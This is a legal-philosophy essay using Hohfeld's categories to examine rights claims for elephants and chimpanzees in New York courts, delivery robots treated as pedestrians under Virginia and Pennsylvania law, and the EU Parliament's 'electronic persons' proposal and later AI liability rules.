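The best defence of reciprocity starts from the way claims restrict other people. My claim that you not hit me takes away your liberty to hit me, and you might reasonably ask what you get in exchange. Peters, drawing on articles by the law professor Richard Cupp, answered with a social contract in which society gives its members rights and they agree, at least by implication, to accept responsibilities. People in Hobbes's state of nature have a reason to give up their liberty to attack one another if others give it up too. A chimpanzee can't make or keep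 such a bargain. If Tommy had a claim against his neighbours, they would have a new duty to him and receive none in return.

Infants and adults in a coma can't make the bargain either. Judge Fahey, of the New York Court of Appeals, made this point in 2018 when the court declined to hear a later case about Tommy. He added that nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for one's child or for a parent with dementia. Peters had dealt with the problem in a footnote, saying that "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". This changes the thesis so that a right-holder no longer needs to be able to have duties, as long as it belongs to a group whose members generally can.

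There are reasons to care about the group. Most infants will grow up and take on duties. Everyone who accepts the contract was once an infant and may one day have dementia, so they have an interest in protecting people at those stages. The rule also means that no one has to pass an intelligence test to be protected. DiFiore objected that Wilson's approach seemed to need such a test for animals, though Wilson agreed that no one should apply it to humans.

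Wilson replied that a contract depends on consent, and that under contract theory some members of a species can't consent for the others. A person with a profound lifelong disability never joins the contract. In his view, we give such people rights because we want to, whether out of charity, religion or a fear of where the alternative would lead. He thought the majority had confused who can *confer* rights with who can *hold* them, since we can confer rights on elephants even though they can't confer any on us.

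This seems right. People who make a contract can agree to benefit someone who isn't party to it, as when two brothers agree to support their mother. The contract explains why the brothers have duties, but they could have chosen to support someone else. A defender of reciprocity can still say that people have stronger reasons to protect future members of their community, or their own children, than to protect elephants. That is a good reason to be slow to give elephants claims, but it doesn't show that elephants can't have them.

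If membership of the human species is enough, then duties no longer explain who has the right, and we are left with DiFiore's view that humans have it because they are human. Rivera called this question-begging. It fairly describes past cases, since no American court had granted the writ to an animal, but it does little to answer someone who asks whether the law should change.

The dissenters also relied on the example of slavery. In 1772 a writ of habeas corpus freed James Somerset, an enslaved man held on a ship bound for Jamaica. DiFiore called the comparison with an elephant "odious", and the dissenters insisted that they were not equating the two. Somerset's case does show that judges could use the writ for someone whom others claimed as property. But it doesn't count against reciprocity, because enslaved people were able to have duties, and the law punished them harshly for breaking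 the ones it imposed. Infants are a better counterexample because they have rights but are not able to have duties.

### Does a law against cruelty give the animal a claim?

In New York it is a crime to torture an animal, to abandon one in a public place, or to send one by rail without periodically letting it out to rest and eat. Peters listed these laws to show that animals have protection without having rights. Wilson thought such laws are rights. He inferred, for example, that bald eagles have a right not to be captured, because federal law forbids people to capture or kill them without a permit.

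This inference is too quick, because a duty can concern a being without being owed to it, and A's claim goes with a duty owed *to A*. The owner of a historic house may have a duty not to knock it down, but she doesn't owe this to the house. In Kramer's example, John's duty to report his grumbling parents concerned them but was owed to someone else. People could owe the duty about eagles to the public, which wants eagles to exist. The permits fit this reading, because they let officials release people from the duty on the public's behalf.

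Cruelty laws are harder to explain this way, because a dog, unlike a house, has a welfare of its own. The duty not to torture a dog can't be owed just to its owner, because the owner has the same duty and can't excuse anyone else from it. The other candidates are the public and the dog. Kant thought we owe it to ourselves and other people not to be cruel to animals, partly because cruelty dulls our sympathy for one another. An interest theorist can say we owe it to the dog, while a will theorist will look for whoever controls the duty, usually a prosecutor.

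The answer affects what happens after a breach. If a man starves his horse and owed the duty only to the public, the state can punish him for a crime, but legally he hasn't wronged the horse, and the horse has no claim for anyone to enforce. Some of Wilson's other examples look more like claims. New Yorkers can leave money in trust for a pet, and courts can enforce the trust. If the trustee spends a cat's money on himself, we would naturally say he has cheated the cat. Even so, an opponent of the group pointed out to Jaffe that the statute on pet trusts never refers to animals as persons.

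These laws wouldn't have helped Happy in any case, because the group didn't allege that the zoo had broken them.

### Is personhood all or nothing?

Jaffe wrote that the law sorts entities in a "simple, binary, 'all-or-nothing' fashion", in which persons have rights and duties and things do not. Later writers have exaggerated this remark. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, quote her as saying that there is no "in-between" position of personhood, but that sentence isn't in her judgment.

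In fact, she described several categories between person and thing. She cited a New York court that in 1979 had placed a pet "somewhere in between a person and a piece of personal property", and commentators who call animals "quasi-persons". She also said that animals have a right to be free from physical abuse, which is hard to reconcile with a strict division between persons and things. DiFiore's opinion also leaves room for a middle category, since it held that animals are not persons but are not the equivalent of "things" either.

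Part of the difficulty is that "Is it a person?" can mean two things. One is whether it can hold any legal positions, which is a yes-or-no question. The other is which positions it holds, and legal persons differ a great deal in this. A company can own land and sue people, but it can't get habeas corpus, because nobody can lock it up. An infant can own a house but can't sell it. The group wanted Happy to count as a person for one purpose. If it had won, she would have had a claim against the zoo but no right to vote or own land.

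DiFiore didn't believe that the claims would stop with Happy. One claim for one elephant doesn't logically imply any others, but the reason for it might. If Happy has a claim because she is intelligent and makes her own choices, dolphins, dogs and pigs might have one too. Wilson replied that judges are used to drawing such lines case by case, and that the writ freed few enslaved people after Somerset. Jaffe thought that the possibility of many more cases was no reason to refuse a good one.

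The same worry came up in Hawaii. A ruling there would probably bind the parties only with regard to the elephants Mari and Vaigai, according to WTOP News' *Should Animals Have Human Rights?* (2026). Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă* (2026), a Romanian report on the November hearing, says that Justice McKenna asked whether the right would stop at mammals or extend to octopuses, reptiles and insects. Justice Eddins asked whether the Great Gazoo, an intelligent alien from the cartoon *The Flintstones*, could petition for release if humans held him captive. Gazoo could presumably sign a contract and pay a fine, so he would pass Peters's test, but he would fail DiFiore's because he isn't human.

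## Delivery robots as pedestrians in Virginia: whose rights are they?

While the Nonhuman Rights Project was losing its cases in New York, Virginia's legislators wrote in a statute that delivery robots have the rights of a pedestrian. These robots are boxes on wheels that carry meals and parcels along sidewalks. One popular model looks like a picnic cooler, weighs 44 pounds and has a top speed of 3.7 miles an hour, according to FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?*.

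### The Virginia and Pennsylvania laws

Virginia passed the first American law on delivery robots in 2017. The law let them use sidewalks, shared paths and crosswalks unless a locality prohibited this, according to the summary in LegiScan's *VA HB2016* (2017). The Code of Virginia's *Electric personal delivery devices* (2017) required each robot to carry a plate with its owner's name and contact details. In 2020 legislators changed the robots' legal name to "personal delivery devices" and raised the weight limit from 50 pounds to 500, as LegiScan's *VA SB758* (2020) records.

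The present rules are in the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*. While a device is using a sidewalk or crosswalk, it has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian" in the same circumstances. The same section adds some requirements that no pedestrian has to meet:

- the device must display its own number and identify its operator;
- it must have brakes and may not go faster than 10 miles an hour on sidewalks and crosswalks;
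- the operator must have at least $100,000 of liability insurance;
- anyone who uses a device to commit a crime is criminally liable for it.

The operator is the company, or its agent, that controls or monitors the robot's navigation. A customer who orders a meal is not an operator, and neither is a business that only arranges the delivery. A robot may also be able to navigate without active control, so it may cross a road with nobody steering it.

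Pennsylvania instead changed the definition of "pedestrian". Since January 2021 the word has covered a person on foot, a disabled person using a wheelchair or similar device, and "a personal delivery device", according to the state transport department's *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021). Rules about pedestrians in the state's vehicle code therefore apply to delivery robots too, unless there is an exception.

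The new definition doesn't mention rights. But PennDOT's guide for companies, *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, adds that the devices "are afforded the same rights" as pedestrians, with three exceptions. One is that a robot must give way to all pedestrians on a sidewalk. Taken literally, this exception requires two robots that meet on a sidewalk to give way to each other, since both are pedestrians.

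Pennsylvania also requires the company running a robot to get authorisation every year. For the first 180 days, an operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot. After that, someone must monitor it remotely. The robot must display a telephone number for reporting accidents and insurance claims, under Pennsylvania Statutes' *Equipment*. Delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx had pushed for such laws, while the Teamsters union and advocates for pedestrians and disabled people opposed them, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*.

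Estimates of how many states have such laws vary. Around the start of 2021, soon after Pennsylvania passed its law, FindLaw gave a figure of 12, relying on the news site Axios. At about the same time, Yeadon Borough in Pennsylvania told its residents in *Personal Delivery Devices Now Permitted in Pedestrian Areas and Roadways* that more than 20 states allowed the robots. The two sources may have counted different things, since a state can allow the robots without calling them pedestrians.

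*Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026) reports that Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have since banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes. By April 2026, more than 4,300 people in Chicago had signed a petition to pause the city's robot programme, and over a quarter of them had also reported incidents, including collisions and injuries.

### Gunkel's reading and Basbøll's

David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology who takes the idea of robot rights seriously, used the Virginia law to show that rights need not be human rights. He accepted that the legislators weren't trying to settle whether robots have moral standing. On Twitter, he and the political scientist Josh Gellers sometimes cited the law more bluntly, as proof that some robots already have legal rights.

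Thomas Basbøll, who blogs at Copenhagen Business School, replied in *The Virginia Incident*, a blog post from August 2022, that the law gives rights to people who operate robots. He initially summed up the other side as holding that "delivery robots have rights to operate in Virginia". Gunkel objected to this wording, and after private correspondence the two agreed on how to state their disagreement.

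On Gunkel's reading, Virginia law gives a delivery robot itself the same rights and responsibilities as a pedestrian when it is on a sidewalk or crosswalk. Drivers therefore have Hohfeldian legal relations with robots, as they do with people. On Basbøll's reading, the law gives rights only to the robots' owners, and the legal relation is between the driver and the operator. Other people must treat the robots as if they were pedestrians, and the operators must make sure that the robots follow the rules for pedestrians.

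So they agree that a driver has to stop for the robot, but disagree about who the driver owes that duty to.

Basbøll compares the robot to a plank that someone is carrying down the street. If the plank hits a passer-by, the person carrying it, not the plank, has wronged the passer-by. The carrier's duty extends along the whole length of the plank. Basbøll thinks an operator's right extends in the same way to a robot that may be miles away.

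He also argues that, for Hohfeld, only persons can have rights and duties. This is a fair account of Hohfeld, but it doesn't help much here, because legislators can create new legal persons, as they did with companies. Gunkel could say that the Virginia legislature made the robot a person for the purpose of crossing the road. We have to check the law's wording to see whether it did.

### A person riding a bicycle

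Both sides can cite the wording. A neighbouring section, the Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths*, gives "all the rights and duties of a pedestrian" to "a person riding a bicycle" on a sidewalk. The next sentence gives the same rights and duties to a personal delivery device. The legislators could have written "a person operating a personal delivery device" if they had meant the operator, so their choice of words supports Gunkel.

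But they may have had another reason to name the device. A cyclist is on the sidewalk with her bicycle, but a robot's operator may be at a desk across town, where a pedestrian's rights on a sidewalk are no use to her. The same section forbids any "person" to operate a robot on a sidewalk where signs prohibit it, which treats the robot's journey as something a person does.

Basbøll's best evidence is the Code of Virginia's section on electric power-assisted bicycles, which gives "an electric power-assisted bicycle or an operator" of one all the rights, privileges and duties "of a bicycle or the operator of a bicycle". Read literally, this means that ordinary bicycles in Virginia have rights too. Nobody believes that, so the legislators must sometimes have named a machine when they meant its user, much as a waiter might say that table six wants the bill. They added this section in 2020, the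 same year they rewrote the rules on robots.

A defender of Gunkel's reading can answer that the bicycle clause mentions the operator, so a court can easily give the rights to her. The robot clause mentions no person who could hold the rights instead of the robot.

The list of requirements for robots seems to me more telling than either clause. It begins "A personal delivery device shall" and requires the device to obey traffic signals, include an identifying number and have a braking system. We might say that a robot obeys a signal, but it can't install its own brakes or print its own number. Those duties must belong to the people who build or run it, even though the device is the subject of the sentence. If we can't tell from the grammar who has the duties, we may not be able to tell who has the rights either. Pennsylvania's drafters were more careful about naming who has the duty. In Pennsylvania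 Consolidated Statutes' *Equipment* (2020), the "authorized entity", meaning the company, may not operate a robot without the right equipment.

Some of the other positions make little sense unless a company has them. Virginia's localities may not license or tax the robots or require insurance for them. In Hohfeld's terms, the localities have a disability, so someone has an immunity. A robot has no money to pay a tax, so the immunity benefits only its owner or operator. The Code of Virginia also forbids police to stop a pedestrian for breaking certain rules about crossing the road, and courts may not admit evidence from such a stop. If this applies to robots, it presumably protects the company, since a robot won't be tried.

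The robot's rights are also weaker than a pedestrian's in some respects. It must yield to people on foot, or at least not interfere with them unreasonably, and a locality may ban robots from particular sidewalks. The robot, or its operator, therefore has a liberty to use a sidewalk, but the locality has the power to end that liberty.

### One collision

Suppose a robot is on a marked crosswalk at an intersection without traffic lights. It belongs to a delivery company, and an employee is monitoring it from an office. Maria drives up, fails to stop and hits the robot. The collision wrecks it and dents her car.

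Under the Code of Virginia's *Drivers to stop for pedestrians*, a driver must stop for "any pedestrian" who is crossing in her lane, or who is approaching it from the next one. A pedestrian must not enter an intersection in disregard of approaching traffic. If these rules apply to robots, the two readings fill in the positions like this:

| | Gunkel's reading | Basbøll's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who was at liberty to cross? | The robot | The company, by sending the robot across |
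| To whom did Maria owe a duty to stop? | The robot | The company |
| Who had a duty not to disregard the traffic? | The robot | The company |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Basbøll himself treats a driver's duty to stop as the correlative of a pedestrian's right to cross, but if that right is a liberty, its correlative is only a no-claim. Maria's duty to stop comes from the separate rule about drivers. If the legislature repealed that rule, the robot could still be at liberty to cross whenever there was a gap in the traffic.

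The second row has a third possible answer. Failing to stop is normally a traffic infraction, which the state punishes, so Maria may have owed that duty to the public. This would resemble the federal rule against capturing eagles, which doesn't obviously give the eagles a claim. The company would then have to rely on a more ordinary duty that Maria owed it, not to damage its property carelessly.

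The interest and will theories of rights also support assigning the right to the company rather than the robot. Under the interest theory, the right belongs to the party whose interests the duty protects. The robot presumably has no interests of its own, while the company has an interest in keeping its robots intact. Under the will theory, the right belongs to the party that controls the duty. The company, unlike the robot, can sue Maria, settle with her or let the matter drop.

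#### Who may sue?

The robot can't sue Maria. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that American law treats robots as property, without the legal status to sue or be sued. Virginia's rules on delivery devices don't provide for a lawsuit in a robot's name or appoint anyone to bring one. The company would sue for the value of its property, as it could if Maria had driven into its van.

If the company had leased the robot, the firm that owned it would probably have the claim for the damage, and the company might have lost only some business. The agreed statement of Basbøll's view doesn't separate these cases, because one sentence gives the rights to "owners" and another makes the "operator" a party to the legal relation. A customer whose dinner was spilled would normally complain to whoever sold her the food.

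Basbøll thinks the dispute depends on whether a judge would immediately dismiss any case that a lawyer brought on behalf of a robot. He predicts that a judge would, which seems likely, but a dismissal wouldn't entirely prove his point. The judge might be ruling only that the robot had no power to sue. Infants can't sue on their own either, yet most people think they have claims.

#### Who pays?

If the collision was Maria's fault, she or her insurer pays the company. If the robot rolled out in front of her without warning, she will want money for the dent. The robot has no money, so the law requires its operator to carry insurance for such cases. The minimum of $100,000 covers the "combined operations" of all the devices under an operator's control, so a company with a hundred robots doesn't have to buy more cover than a company with one.

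The outcome is harder to predict if both sides were at fault. Virginia generally refuses compensation to people whose own carelessness contributed to their loss, so a court would have to decide whether the robot's bad crossing counts as the company's carelessness. On Basbøll's reading, the company had the duty to make the robot cross properly, so the court can ask whether it took enough care. On Gunkel's reading, the robot broke its own duty, and the court needs a further rule to make the company responsible, like the rule that makes employers responsible for their employees' conduct.

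Maria's punishment would depend on what she had hit. The Code of Virginia's *Careless driving and infliction of injury or death on vulnerable road users* makes her offence a serious misdemeanour if it kills or causes serious bodily injury to a "vulnerable road user" who is crossing lawfully. The term includes pedestrians, but she is unlikely to face the heavier charge for damaging the robot, however badly, because the injury must be bodily.

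If a police officer had told Maria only that "the robot has rights," she wouldn't have known whether it was at liberty to cross, whether she had to stop for it, whom she had wronged, or where to send the bill for her car.

One of Basbøll's readers drew a comparison with chess, where players say "I am white" and nobody takes them literally. The reader suggested separating the rules of the game from the rules that apply when someone breaks them. In normal traffic, it doesn't matter to Maria whether the thing on the crosswalk is a person, a robot steered by someone or a robot steering itself. Once something has gone wrong, it may matter who is to blame. Basbøll gave a similar answer when another reader asked about a robot that loses contact with its operator and keeps going. He said the operator is still responsible and can still expect drivers to treat the robot as a pedestrian, because drivers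 can't tell who is in control.

The two readings would differ more if the company went out of business and left a robot driving around. On Gunkel's reading, the robot might still have a claim that Maria stop, but on Basbøll's there would be no operator for her to owe anything to. However, the robot has its rights only "subject to the requirements" of the section, which include an operator with insurance, so it may have lost them on Gunkel's reading too.

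### Can a robot have responsibilities?

On Gunkel's reading, the robot has a pedestrian's responsibilities as well as rights. Jorge Silva Sampaio, a legal theorist, has an argument against this in *I, Robot have rights! Haven't I?* (2024). Duties, liberties and powers are about what their holder does, so Sampaio thinks only something capable of intentional action can have them. Claims and immunities are about what other people must do or are unable to do, so the law can give these to a robot and someone else can enforce them on its behalf.

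This is Lyons's division between active and passive rights, with duties added to the active side. Applied to the collision, it means the robot can't have had a duty to watch the traffic or a liberty to cross, but it could have had a claim that Maria stop. Drivers would then owe duties to the robot while the company had all the responsibilities, a mixture that neither Gunkel nor Basbøll proposed.

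The argument works better for duties than for liberties. If a robot cannot have duties, it has no duty to stay off the crosswalk, so by Hohfeld's definition it is at liberty to be there. The same is true of a fallen branch. To avoid this conclusion, Sampaio needs a liberty to be more than the absence of a duty. It could be a permission addressed to someone able to use it, like the one the lawmaker gave Martha but not Jane in Michael Green's example.

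Robots stop at red lights and go round people, but Sampaio's standard for acting intentionally requires more. As Carpentier (2024) describes it in *Which rights?*, the holder of a right must be able to understand a rule and act for reasons that come from it. A robot that brakes because its software has detected a red light does what the rule requires, but this doesn't show that it understands the rule, just as stopping at the right floor doesn't show that a lift understands which floor someone wants.

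Mathieu Carpentier, a law professor in Toulouse, doesn't think the distinction between active and passive rights can tell us which rights require agency. He argues that a right to education is a claim, but it makes no sense to give it to something that can't learn. He concludes that if rights require agency, claims do too. This doesn't seem to follow, because what a claim requires of its holder depends on what it is a claim to. A right to education requires a holder that can learn, but a claim that Maria stop her car seems to require only a holder that she could run over.

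Carpentier's main objection is that there is no limit on how the law can assign legal positions. On his account, something has a legal right whenever a legal rule gives it one, whether it is a river, a coffee cup or a unicorn. A pointless rule is still law, just as a treaty on navigating a river can remain valid after the river dries up. His best example is a company, which has duties and the power to make contracts but can act only through people, such as the chief executive who signs for it. He therefore separates *having* a right from "actioning" it, which means exercising, waiving, transferring or enforcing it. Only actioning a right requires the abilities on Sampaio's list, and someone else can do it for the holder.

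By the same reasoning, Virginia could give a robot a duty to yield to pedestrians and leave the company's staff to make sure it does. Carpentier is persuasive about this, but he wrongly claims that when someone has a liberty, other people have a duty not to interfere with it. Hohfeld criticised the same step in Lord Lindley's judgment. The mistake matters for Maria because even if the robot was at liberty to cross, this wouldn't explain why she had to stop.

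The legislature's power to give robots rights or duties also doesn't show that it did so. Carpentier's account makes everything depend on the legal rule, and Gunkel and Basbøll disagree about what Virginia's rule is. The comparison with companies doesn't help Gunkel much. A company has its own money, officers who act for it and a name people can sue it under, so it matters in practice whether a duty belongs to the company or to its shareholders. Virginia gave its robots identifying numbers but no assets, and it required the operators to carry the insurance. Even if the duty to yield belongs to the robot, someone it knocks over still has to claim against the operator.

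Carpentier ends by asking what we would be trying to achieve by giving robots rights. He thinks companies have rights so that the economy can function, and rivers have them to protect the environment, but he finds the purpose much less clear for robots. FindLaw suggests that the delivery laws call the robot a pedestrian because that was the easiest way to regulate a moving box among people on a sidewalk. The label lets drivers and operators use rules they already know, and this works just as well if all the rights belong to the company.

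## The European Parliament's "electronic persons" and the quarrel over robot rights

In 2017, Virginia's legislators wrote that delivery robots have rights, although those rights probably belong to companies. The same year, members of the European Parliament started a much louder argument about robot rights by suggesting a legal status for robots that consisted mainly of a duty.

### One option out of six

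The European Parliament can't propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, asked for a law on who should pay when robots cause harm. Members of the Parliament thought the existing rules left a gap. Someone injured by a robot can usually get compensation from a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. But a robot that learns from its own experience might do something nobody could have foreseen, and then no one may have to compensate the victim.

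The resolution listed six options for the Commission to study:

- compulsory insurance, as for cars;
- a fund to compensate victims when no insurance covers the damage;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who pay into a fund or insure jointly;
- a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot;
- a register that links each robot to its fund by a number;
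- in the long run, a status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Members were cautious about the last option. They wrote elsewhere in the resolution that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. In the annex, their detailed recommendations on liability include insurance and a fund but don't mention electronic persons. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Mady Delvaux, the member who led the work, said she wanted to start a discussion about liability and wasn't presenting the new status as the best solution.

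Suppose a hospital robot learns a new route by itself, runs into a visitor called Luc and breaks his arm, and nobody has been careless. If the robot were an electronic person, it would owe Luc compensation. Luc would have the matching claim, so the most obvious right in this proposal belongs to the injured person.

The robot would probably need a few positions of its own to pay. If it owned its fund, other people would have a duty not to take the money, and the robot would need a power to transfer some of it to Luc. Someone would also need a power to speak for it in court, perhaps to dispute Luc's account of the accident. Legislators could avoid creating even these positions by having an insurer hold the money. But the resolution left room for a wider status. It suggested that electronic personality might apply whenever robots deal with other people independently, and it mentioned machines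 that negotiate and conclude contracts, which would need a power to do so.

The hospital and the manufacturer might gain more than the robot would. If the robot's duty to compensate Luc replaced any duty of theirs, they would be at liberty not to pay him. If it were an additional duty, Luc would just have one more party to sue. The resolution doesn't specify which kind of duty it would be.

### The open letter

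In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission a letter opposing the idea. Euronews (2018) reported that they called the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, wrote the letter. In her appeal for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she quoted the sentence about electronic persons and said she was fighting "this drift". The letter had 257 signatories by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018), the blog of a research group at Utrecht University.

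The signatories opposed modelling the new status on a natural person, meaning a human being. They thought a robot would then acquire human rights, such as the rights to remuneration and citizenship mentioned in the passage Gizmodo quotes, and that this would contradict both the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European human rights convention. They also rejected the model of a company, because a company has people who represent and direct it and a robot doesn't.

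The argument about human rights depends on a premise that the resolution doesn't contain. The resolution raised the possibility of a *specific* legal status for robots, and even of a new legal category with its own features. A duty to compensate people doesn't require citizenship. A foreign tourist who breaks a shop window has to pay for it, and so does a company whose van drives into one. Even a status modelled on natural persons wouldn't include every right, since infants are natural persons and can't vote.

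The worry still has some basis. Human rights documents often give rights to "everyone", and the First Protocol to the European convention protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". If legislators called a robot a person and gave it a fund, a court might have to decide whether this protection covered the fund. But that is a single right, which companies already have, and it is very different from a right to wages or a passport.

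The objection to the company model is more careful, because it addresses how the status would work. Still, the law could require someone to act for the robot, as it does for an infant who owns a house. The resolution's proposed register would also have linked each robot to some people by listing those who contributed to its fund.

The signatories had a better argument that didn't depend on robots having rights. MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reports their fear that electronic personhood would let manufacturers escape responsibility. Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert who hadn't signed the letter, told Gizmodo that the status would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. If the robot's fund pays for Luc's arm and the manufacturer owes nothing, the manufacturer has less reason to make the next robot safer. This objection is strong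 if the robot's duty replaces the manufacturer's, but weaker if the manufacturer's duty remains.

*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, notes that the status was a way to assign liability, while the signatories rejected legal personality for robots "whatever the legal status model". They therefore opposed even a status that gave robots no human rights.

### A citizen robot

In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that Sophia, a humanoid robot that could hold simple conversations, was now a citizen. This was a publicity stunt. Citizenship usually includes a liberty to live in the country, an immunity against deportation, and perhaps a claim to help from an embassy. Nobody specified whether Sophia acquired any of these, whether it could own money, or whether its maker could still sell it or take it apart.

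The Parliament's resolution, by contrast, named one duty, with a fairly clear purpose, and left the rest of the status for later study. Yet people often mention the two together as steps toward robot rights, and the titles sound similar. If a newspaper reports that a robot has become a "citizen" or a "person", readers can't tell from the title whether anyone has gained a claim, lost a liberty or acquired a duty.

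### What the EU did instead

By 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea of electronic persons. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) said it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed putting the duty on operators instead, and compared them to the owner of a car. An operator could be the hospital that uses the robot, or a company that keeps supplying its data and software. If there were several, Luc could claim the full amount from any one of them, and they could then divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk. Under the proposal, operators of high-risk autonomous systems would have to pay even if they had done nothing wrong.

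This solves much of the problem that led to the 2017 proposal. Luc doesn't have to find a careless human if the law makes the hospital pay whether or not anyone was careless. On the same day, the Parliament also opposed legal personality for AI in its recommendations on intellectual property, according to Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework*.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, as Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) reports. A new Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It extends the rules on defective products to software, so the duties fall on manufacturers and developers.

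The argument in Brussels is still about whether these duties go far enough. *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms*, published in January 2026 by a member of the Parliament and his adviser (Lagodinsky and Vogelezang, 2026), complained that European law didn't settle who in "the human world" should answer for the harm chatbots cause. Other members have called for the withdrawn directive to be revived. The Commission defended the withdrawal in October, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). A Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in your house, as quoted in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

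The Parliament has also proposed new AI-related rights for people. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that MEPs voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that would add protection of personal identity and likeness to the EU's Charter, along with a right to clearer information about automated decisions.

### Gunkel's complaint

David Gunkel thinks that people on all sides have argued about robot rights without asking what a right is. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, a short essay for general readers, he sets out Hohfeld's four elements and calls rights "manifold and complex". In his view, people commonly make the mistake of assuming that "robot rights" must mean "human rights", so anyone who suggests one right for a robot seems to have suggested all human rights. He says this mistake appears in newspapers, academic writing and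 policy debates.

Gunkel's example comes from two French lawyers, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, who proposed giving home robots a right to privacy to protect the family's personal data. Gunkel counts Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, as a home robot and says we could give it this right without also giving it the vote.

He is clearly right about the vote. But he describes the privacy right as "the claim to privacy or the immunity from disclosure", and these would protect against different things. A claim would mean that a hacker had a duty to Alexa not to copy its recordings, which would be little help to a family worried about the police. An immunity would mean that a court could not impose a duty on Alexa to disclose the recordings, although it might still order Amazon to do so. It would do little for a family worried about hackers.

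The example shows that having one right needn't mean having others, but it is a weak case for giving this one to a machine. The recordings matter because the family has an interest in keeping its conversations private, and the family is in a better position than Alexa to decide who may hear them. A law could give the family both the claim and the immunity without giving Alexa any rights.

Gunkel is sometimes careless himself. He says that the right to a toaster could be "an exclusive privilege for use", but a privilege in Hohfeld's sense can't exclude anyone. He attributes the 2017 resolution to the Commission and says its purpose was social inclusion and legal integration, but the Parliament wrote it, mainly to get victims paid. He also says that the resolution and the open letter both assume that everything is either a person or property, but the resolution raised the possibility of a new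 category. These slips don't refute his complaint, though they suggest that the mistake is easy to make.

### Walks, soup and chess

Guido Löhr, a philosopher of technology, makes the related complaint in *Robot rights in joint action* (2022) that the debate suffers from "an overly narrow understanding of what rights are". Sceptics ask why a robot without feelings should have a right to vote, to marry or not to be sold. Löhr sets these rights aside and looks at the small entitlements people have when they do something together.

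His examples are about two people, Arnold and Anita:

- They go for a walk and Arnold goes too fast for Anita to keep up. He isn't entitled to do this, and she may ask him to slow down.
- They go hiking and Arnold gets tired and leaves without a word. Anita had a claim that he tell her, and now she is owed an explanation.
- They make soup and Anita puts in too much salt, though she knows that Arnold dislikes it. He may expect an apology.
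- They play chess and Arnold moves his king two squares. Anita may point out that he can't.

No government grants or enforces these rights, and most people wouldn't think of them in an argument about robots. They are also directed. Anita owed it to Arnold in particular not to oversalt the soup they were making, even though he has no general right to well-seasoned soup.

Löhr then supposes that Anita is a robot without consciousness. She is what he calls a "cooperob", a robot that can assess criticism, state its own conditions for working with someone and refuse if they aren't met. In one version she works for a family, and John keeps pushing her. She tells him to stop, and when he doesn't, she refuses to make him a sandwich until he apologises. Löhr thinks we could properly say that John wasn't entitled to push her.

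He argues, roughly, that whether we use words such as "entitled" and "wrong" correctly depends mainly on what the words do in conversation. In his view, one of their main uses is to help people cooperate, by showing them what others expect and whether those others are still willing to continue. The words could serve the same purpose with a cooperob, so he concludes that we wouldn't be misusing them if we said it had entitlements.

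The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Löhr says he assumes without arguing for it. A statement can be useful without being true. A parent might stop a child from kicking a vending machine by saying that kicking hurts it, but that doesn't show that the machine feels pain. Löhr can answer that a vending machine doesn't respond to reasons, whereas a cooperob would accept a good excuse and reject a bad one. That difference is real, but we still need an argument that responding to reasons is enough to be owed something.

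He also argues that the entitlements can't just be those of the company that owns the robot. If Anita oversalts the soup, Arnold corrects her, because the company would only tell him that she is still learning. But this may show only that correcting her is more useful than complaining to the company. People teach their phone's keyboard a new word instead of writing to the manufacturer, without thinking that the keyboard owed them the right spelling.

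The theories of rights disagree about Anita. An interest theorist would ask what good John's apology does her, and it may do none if she has no feelings or welfare. A will theorist might be more willing to grant her a right, because Anita can insist on an apology or let John off, which resembles the control that will theorists look for. So a robot might have a stronger case for rights than an infant under the will theory, which some people will count as another objection to the theory.

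The chess example fits less well than the others. When Arnold moves his king two squares, he lacks a liberty to do so and, because the move isn't valid, also a power to change the position on the board that way. Löhr uses "not entitled" for both, although he refers to Hohfeld's distinctions elsewhere in the paper.

Löhr says that none of this gives a robot human rights, a vote or even a right not to be harmed, and that its owner remains responsible if it breaks other people's property. His positive argument may fail, but the examples still support his complaint, because showing that robots shouldn't vote doesn't settle whether you can owe one an apology.

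### Who makes the mistake?

According to the headline in MIT Technology Review, for example, Europeans were arguing over whether robots should have "rights", but the report underneath was mostly about insurance and paying for damage.

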